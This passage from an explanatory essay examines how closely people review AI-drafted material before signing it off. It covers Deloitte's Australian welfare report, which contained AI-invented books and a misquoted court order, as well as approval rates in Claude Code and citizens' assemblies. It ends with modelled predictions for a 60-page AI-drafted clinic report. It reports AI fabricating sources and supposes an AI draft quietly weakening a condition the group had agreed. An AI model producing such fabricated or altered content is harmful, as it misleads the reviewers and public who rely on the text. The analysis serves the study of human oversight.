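Commands, ratings and clinic notes are short, but in 2025 errors from AI also got through several stages of approval in a 237-page report. Australia's employment department had hired the consulting firm Deloitte to review the system behind its welfare compliance rules. Newsday (2025) puts the fee at A$440,000. If each page of the report held 400 words, an average reader would need more than six and a half hours to read it.

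Emails released by the Department of Employment and Workplace Relations show that one official examined the footnotes three days before the final report was due. On 1 July 2025 she sent Deloitte a list of 12 "formatting issues". Nine were broken links and three were missing or misplaced page numbers. She even spotted a stray space in a web address in footnote 127.

The report Deloitte delivered cited two books by the legal scholar Lisa Burton Crawford on six pages. Crawford confirmed that neither exists. The citations gave a title, a publisher and page numbers but no link, so a search for broken links would not have caught them. The official was only listing formatting faults, and colleagues may have reviewed the substance separately, but nobody removed the citations to the invented books before publication.

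Chris Rudge, who researches health and welfare law at the University of Sydney, noticed the problems after the report was published and alerted the media, according to Fortune (October 2025). A journalist then told the department about more errors. The report quoted a federal judge, citing paragraphs 25 and 26 of a court order that has no such paragraphs. In a later line-by-line check of the references, several sources could not be found, and others had the wrong date or the wrong parliamentary committee. In one reference, the two authors' first names were swapped.

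Deloitte acknowledged that it had used generative AI to summarise the court case and to complete and format citations, and that this had probably contributed to the errors. In letters released by the Department of Employment and Workplace Relations, a senior official objected that the department had agreed to the use of AI only for analysing computer code. She demanded that Deloitte return the final instalment of A$97,587.11, about 22% of the fee. Deloitte corrected the report and maintained that its findings and recommendations had not changed.

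Even if Deloitte is right that the errors did not affect the advice, a client who can't repeat the analysis judges its soundness partly by the citations. The official wrote that the errors risked undermining the analysis's "substance and credibility".

The case also shows that reading a document isn't enough to verify it. A person could have carefully read and understood all 237 pages and still believed the invented books were real. She would have had to know the field, as Rudge did, or look up the sources to catch them. The report had at least 138 footnotes. At three minutes each, checking them all would have taken about seven hours, roughly as long as reading the report.

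In November 2025, Fortune (2025) described similar allegations about a Deloitte report for a Canadian government. Such cases become known only when someone finds the errors, so we can't use them to estimate how often long reports contain such errors.

### Length, repetition, ownership and liability

The cases differ in several ways at once, so no comparison between them isolates a single cause.

| What people approved | Length | Repetition | Whose work | Who bore the cost of a mistake | Result |
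|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Commands in Claude Code | One command | Dozens or hundreds a day | The user's own project | Mainly the user | 97% approved |
| Dangerous command in the tester study | One command | One among many prompts | A project set up for the study | Nobody | 13.6% refused |
| Plans in Claude Code | One plan | Probably less frequent | The user's own project | Mainly the user | 39% rejected |
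| Students' audit reports | About 50 words | About two per student | A class exercise | Nobody | 94% submitted unedited |
| Chronic-disease reports | Several short sections | Eight per physician | Part of the physician's job | The physician, if the report went to a patient | 8.3% of content changed |
| Deloitte's report | 237 pages | Once | Deloitte's, for a client | Deloitte, the department and the public | Invented sources published |

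People let through some of the shortest items, so length can't be the main reason for neglect in these cases. A person can read a command in seconds and the students' reports in 13 seconds. Shortening a draft makes it possible to check, but doesn't give anyone a reason to check it. A long report may still get less scrutiny than a short one with the same stakes, but none of these studies varied the length.

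The evidence on repetition is better. Testers who had seen 50 prompts refused the dangerous command less than a third as often as testers near the start. But the students submitted only about two AI-drafted reports each and still left almost all of them unedited, so people can neglect a draft before they tire of reviewing.

People seem to check AI output more carefully when the work is their own, judging by the weaker automation bias among experts doing their own kind of work. But Claude Code users still switch off approval prompts on their own projects. The tool may have worked well for them so far, and a developer who keeps backups can undo many mistakes.

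Liability is the most plausible reason the physicians checked more than the students, but the evidence comes from three physicians' own reports of the time they spent. Deloitte was also liable and had a reputation to protect, but it still delivered the invented sources. One possible reason is that the firm and the department could each assume the other had checked the references. This problem can grow when a whole group signs off a document.

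The two cases also differed in how much effort checking took. In the chronic-disease study, a chart of the patient's data sat beside the text it supported, so a physician could verify a sentence at a glance. An official reading Deloitte's report would have had to search elsewhere for a cited book and, if she couldn't find it, decide whether it was obscure or did not exist.

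## What this predicts for signing off a long AI-written recommendation report

Suppose a county asks 30 residents to recommend a site for a new clinic. They spend three weekends hearing experts and arguing, and an AI system turns the notes and transcripts into a 60-page report. The organisers email it to the members on a Thursday and ask them to approve it by Sunday. At 400 words a page, the report is 24,000 words long and would take an average reader an hour and 41 minutes. The group had agreed to back one town only if evening buses served the clinic, but the draft backs the town and merely recommends evening buses "where feasible".

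A member who remembers the discussion could catch that change if she read that far. No study appears to have measured how much of an AI-drafted group report its members read before approving it. So any prediction has to rest on evidence about other documents and on a few real cases, in which the AI-assisted texts were much shorter.

### How groups have approved AI-assisted texts

The most detailed case is a citizens' assembly, a group of ordinary people chosen by lottery to study a question and advise the government. *Tekoäly puntaroivan kansalaiskeskustelun tukena* (Jäske, Leino and colleagues, 2025) describes one that met in Finland for six days in early 2025 to discuss household energy use. Its 58 confirmed members each earned €200 if they attended every meeting and answered the surveys.

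The organisers used ChatGPT to condense 27 draft statements of fact into at most ten, and to sort more than 120 draft recommendations under headings. Assembly members then edited the results in small groups. They chose eight facts by vote and voted on each recommendation separately on paper. The final statement included 22 recommendations. After a language edit, the assembly approved the whole statement unanimously by a show of hands.

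The statement was only about four pages long and members had worked on its contents for days, so their approval means much more than a click on "I agree". But it also concealed a lot of disagreement. In a survey at the end of the last meeting, members rated the final recommendations on average 6.35 out of 10 for usefulness (standard deviation 3.1) and 6.33 for truthfulness (standard deviation 3.9). With a spread that wide, some members must have given low scores to recommendations that the assembly had just approved with no votes against.

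Members used their chance to amend the text, but Jäske and colleagues found that editing the AI-condensed facts took longer than the organisers had allowed. One moderator said that members of their group were unhappy with inaccuracies in the facts that other groups had finalised, and thought another round of corrections would have helped. A later fact-check of the eight chosen facts found only one that needed correcting.

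The Finnish members also noticed when their own contributions disappeared. At the third meeting, moderators used ChatGPT to reduce each small group's questions for the experts to two, which members could rank but not edit. Moderators reported that members were annoyed their specific questions went unasked, and that nearly every group ended up with the same ones. Members rated the questions 4.43 out of 10 for usefulness, down from 7.90 at the first meeting, when the organisers also used ChatGPT. The rating had already fallen to 5.59 at the second meeting, when members wrote the questions themselves, so ChatGPT can't explain the whole decline.

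Israeli and Palestinian peacebuilders approved even shorter texts in 2024. *Using Collective Dialogues and AI to Find Common Ground* (Konya, Thorburn and colleagues, 2025) describes how GPT-4 models distilled participants' statements into joint ones. Language experts and representatives of each side reviewed the joint statements, and about 120 participants then voted on every one. The organisers treated this vote as a safeguard against errors by the AI or the reviewers. They published ten statements, each supported by at least 84% of every group taking part.

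Each statement was a single sentence, such as "An immediate ceasefire and release of all hostages", so a participant could hardly vote on it without reading it. The project then combined five of the statements into a letter of about 135 words, which takes 34 seconds to read. The letter begins by describing its authors as "a united body", a phrase that was in none of the statements put to the vote. Voting on each recommendation therefore doesn't ensure that members have approved the text connecting the recommendations.

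Final reports can be much longer than the part that members approve. The EPFL AI Center's *Assemblée citoyenne sur l'intelligence artificielle* (2026) covers an assembly of 40 residents of French-speaking Switzerland. The 20 proposals fill only about five of the report's 34 pages, and much of the rest describes a survey and the assembly's methods. The EPFL AI Center says the citizens drafted and approved the wording of the proposals themselves. In the clinic example, the organisers should say whether a signature covers only the recommendations or all 60 pages.

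A different approach is to let the AI speak for people unless they object. In *Habermolt*, Low, Duys and colleagues (2026) ran a public website where AI agents join discussions on their users' behalf, often while the users are away. Users can edit or withdraw anything their agent writes, and a weekly email shows them the action that seems most likely to misrepresent them. Of the 91 users who had submitted an opinion through an agent hosted by the site, only eight had revised one.

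The other 83 may have read their agents' opinions and agreed with them, but the opinions could be generic. In one discussion, 36 of the 54 opinions that agents wrote without consulting their users began with the same phrase. The arrangement resembles browsewrap, because the text stands even if nobody looks at it. If the clinic's organisers treat silence on Sunday as approval, they will probably get few corrections.

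### How the report differs from a licence agreement

The clinic report is longer than most licences, but its signatories have more reason to read it and more power to change it.

| Feature | Licence agreement | Group's report | Closest finding | How well it transfers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Part in the content | None | Members supplied the ideas | Finnish members noticed when their questions disappeared | Well, for a member's own points |
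| Power to amend | None | Often, until a deadline | Claude Code users reject 39% of AI plans | Fairly well, if objections lead to a new draft |
| Answering for the text | Nobody asks a buyer to defend the terms | Members may have to defend it in public | Physicians liable for AI drafts felt they saved almost no time | Partly, because 30 members share the blame |
| Length | Thousands of words | Tens of thousands | Fewer Germans found an instruction in a longer text | Well for the direction, poorly for the size |
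| Fatigue | Many unrelated documents | One document after days of meetings | Testers refused fewer dangerous commands after 50 prompts | Weakly for a first report, better for a tenth |
| Trust in the drafter | The seller has opposing interests | The drafter seems neutral | Radiologists followed wrong suggestions they thought came from AI | Fairly well |
| Reliance on others | Strangers might read it | 29 known colleagues might read it | Deloitte and its client both let invented sources through | Weakly, because it is a single case |

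Unlike software buyers, members know what the group decided because they took part in the discussions, so they can recognise a mistake in the report without looking anything up. But they may assume they already know what the report says. One Finnish moderator wondered whether members would take less care over their wording if they saw it as raw material for an AI, although no member said so.

People whose names are on a document haven't always helped write it either. *Author contributions to ecological publications* covers 449 papers published in 2010 and reports that 27% of the co-authors took no part in the writing. They may still have read the papers before publication, but the figure suggests that public credit and responsibility are not always enough to get people to work on a text.

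The power to amend is probably the most important difference, but how much it matters depends on what happens after someone objects. Unlike a programmer who rejects an AI's plan, a clinic member who objects on Saturday night may reopen an argument that took three weekends to settle. If there is no time for another draft, she can only accept the whole report or refuse to sign, the same choice a software buyer has.

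Evidence on trust in an AI drafter is mixed. *The Almost Intelligent Revolution* (2026) describes a study in which 1,850 Germans were less willing to join a discussion that AI would help to run, especially if they were already sceptical of AI. It also describes an experiment in which people who judged actual group statements preferred those written by AI to those written by human mediators. The Germans were judging only the idea of AI assistance, so a clinic member might distrust AI in general and still be reassured by a fluent draft.

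Telling members that AI wrote the report would probably make them more suspicious of the whole report, but that wouldn't help them find the sentence about buses. *Flow-by-Flow* (Naito, 2026) cites experiments in which people rated the same text as less accurate when it carried an AI label, whether or not it was true.

Even members who read carefully would find some faults hard to spot. *Can AI Truly Represent Your Voice in Deliberations?* (2025) used 3,000 people's opinions on ten questions to test AI summaries, which tended to under-represent minority views. Most readers would see their own opinion fairly stated and have no reason to object. The members most likely to notice are those whose views were under-represented, and there may be only two or three of them.

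Members may also leave the reading to each other, as the free-rider argument predicts. This can happen even when several people are responsible for a text. Naito cites an estimate that about one in twenty papers accepted at two computer science conferences in 2025 contained at least two references that AI had probably invented. Authors had put their names on those papers and reviewers had approved them.

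### What 30 signatures can reveal

Suppose that 2% of members refuse to sign any report, whatever it says. In the clinic group, 10% read the altered sentence about buses, and half of those who read it object. The chance that a given member refuses is then:

5% + 95% × 2% = 6.9%

On average, about 28 of the 30 members would sign the altered report (30 × 93.1%), and about 29 would sign a sound one (30 × 98%). The organisers could announce overwhelming support in either case.

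The number of signatures is weak evidence of whether the report is sound. Exactly 28 signatures are 2.8 times as likely for the altered report as for a sound one. If one report in ten contained such an alteration, 28 signatures would raise the chance that this one did from 10% to about 24%. However, all 30 members would sign the altered report about 12% of the time.

The reasons that members give are much more useful than the number who sign. If each member has a 5% chance of reading the sentence and objecting to it, and members act independently, the chance that at least one of them names the alteration is:

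1 − 0.95³⁰ ≈ 79%

If a member writes "we made the buses a condition", the organisers know exactly what to check in their notes. A form with only "approve" and "reject" options would not record that comment.

The result depends heavily on how many members read the sentence. The 10% is slightly higher than the share of online research participants who stayed on a consent form long enough to have read it. If only 0.2% of members read the sentence, about the rate at which software shoppers opened licences, the chance that someone names the alteration is 1 − 0.999³⁰ ≈ 3%. About 29 members would sign either version.

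Independence matters just as much. Suppose the condition about buses is in an appendix. In 80% of groups nobody opens the appendix, perhaps because the chair has called it background material. In the other 20%, half the members read it. The average share of members who read the sentence is still 10%, but the chance that someone names the alteration falls to:

0.2 × (1 − 0.75³⁰) ≈ 20%

Adding members wouldn't help if whole groups skip the appendix together. The chance that someone catches the change would stay at 20%, whereas with 300 members acting independently, someone would almost certainly catch it. The average number of signatures wouldn't reveal the problem either, because it would still be about 28 out of 30.

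An omission would be harder to catch than a changed sentence. If 10% of members read the relevant passage and 5% of those readers notice that a minority view is missing, the chance that anyone mentions it is about 14%, even if members act independently.

Organisers could reduce shared neglect by assigning the reading. They could divide the report, including the appendix, into ten parts of 2,400 words, which each take about ten minutes to read, and give each part to three members. If 70% of members read their part and half of those who read the altered sentence objected, the chance of at least one objection would be 1 − 0.65³ ≈ 73%. The 70% is a guess, but people are more likely to read a ten-minute section assigned to them than a 101-minute report for which everyone is responsible.

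### Predictions and what would refute them

The confidence levels here are judgements, because most of the evidence comes from other kinds of document. A good test would randomly assign whole groups to different versions of a report, record how long each page stays open, and plant an alteration that contradicts something the group had agreed. The researchers would correct the alteration before anyone published the report.

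Members of the clinic group will almost certainly open the report more often than software shoppers open licences (95% confidence). Fewer than half will probably read all 60 pages by Sunday (85%). Even at 300 words a minute, reading the report takes 80 minutes, so the second prediction would be wrong if at least 15 of the 30 members spent that long on it and spread their time across all its pages.

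#### Total length

Cutting the report from 60 pages to five will increase the share of members who read all of it (90% confidence). Cutting it to 40 pages will make little difference (75% confidence), because someone who spends ten minutes on it would still read only 15% of it.

The five-page version will probably also draw more objections to specific passages (70%), provided it keeps the passages that matter. The approval rate should change by less than five percentage points (70%), because even in the altered report, reading led only about 5% of members to refuse. Plaut and Bartlett's students refused a short summary slightly more often than a full licence, which weakly supports this prediction.

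These predictions would fail if similar shares of members finished the five-page and 60-page versions, or if members caught a planted alteration more often in the longer one. If both versions contained the same recommendations, a large difference in approval rates between them would refute the prediction about signatures.

#### Executive summaries

Members will catch the same planted alteration far more often in a two-page summary at the front than on page 40 (90%). The summary will also help more of them describe the main recommendations correctly (85%). If members caught the alteration equally often in both places, there would be little reason to put important conditions in the summary.

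A summary will probably make members read less of the full report, though this prediction is less certain (60%). Nobody has shown this effect for consent forms or shops' terms, but clinic members may have more reading to cut than people given those documents, since some would read part of the report if it had no summary. The prediction would be wrong if members spent as long on the main text with a summary as without one.

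The greater danger is that the summary and the report disagree. An AI system might state the bus condition correctly in the summary but weaken it in the detailed recommendation that officials later follow. Members who read only the summary would then approve something different from what the county acts on.

#### Repeated approvals

Members will be less likely to catch an alteration in their tenth report than in their first (75%). Limited time is part of the reason. In Naito's model, reviewers can review carefully only if the number of documents multiplied by the time each one needs is no more than the time they have. A member with four hours a month can read two 60-page reports. If AI allows the organisers to produce five a month, she can read less than half of what she is asked to approve.

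Professional reviewers also become more lenient when they have less time. Naito cites research on patent examiners, who get fewer hours for each application after a promotion. They then search less for earlier inventions and grant more patents, and the patents they grant are less likely to be valid. Examiners review applications for a living, so volunteers with jobs and families would probably struggle at least as much.

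However, members may get better at reviewing with practice, and finding one serious error could make them more careful for months. The decline among software testers occurred over dozens of prompts in a single session, whereas members review one report a month. To test the prediction, researchers could plant an alteration in either the first or the tenth report, chosen at random. If the true decline were as large as the testers' fall from 17% to 5%, researchers would need over 100 members at each stage to detect it reliably, and more if members of the same group influence each other. An equal or higher detection rate in the tenth report would count against the prediction.

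#### Single recommendations and the whole report

Members will record more objections if they vote on each recommendation than if they vote only on the whole report (90%). Suppose the report has 20 recommendations and each member has an independent 5% chance of disliking each one. About 64% of members would then dislike at least one, but nearly all might still approve the report because they support most of it. The Finnish assembly's unanimous vote and mixed ratings fit this pattern.

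Separate votes will probably also lead members to read more of the recommendations (80%), because each vote puts a short text in front of them. But a member who ticks 20 boxes in a row may pay less attention to the last few. Organisers could check for this by giving members the recommendations in different orders. The prediction about objections would be wrong if groups voting on each recommendation raised no more objections than groups voting on the whole report. The prediction about reading would be wrong if the groups voting on each recommendation caught no more planted alterations than the others.

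Separate votes could also encourage vague drafting. Konya and colleagues observe that people agree more easily on abstract statements than on specific ones. Low and colleagues compared ten ways of producing a group statement, using AI models to judge how ready the statements were to put into practice. Statements from the method that best represented the participants' views scored 1.5 to 2.2 out of 5, while those from a model asked to be specific scored 2.9 to 3.9. A vague condition such as "evening buses where feasible" might therefore win more votes than the one the group agreed on, even among members who read every word.
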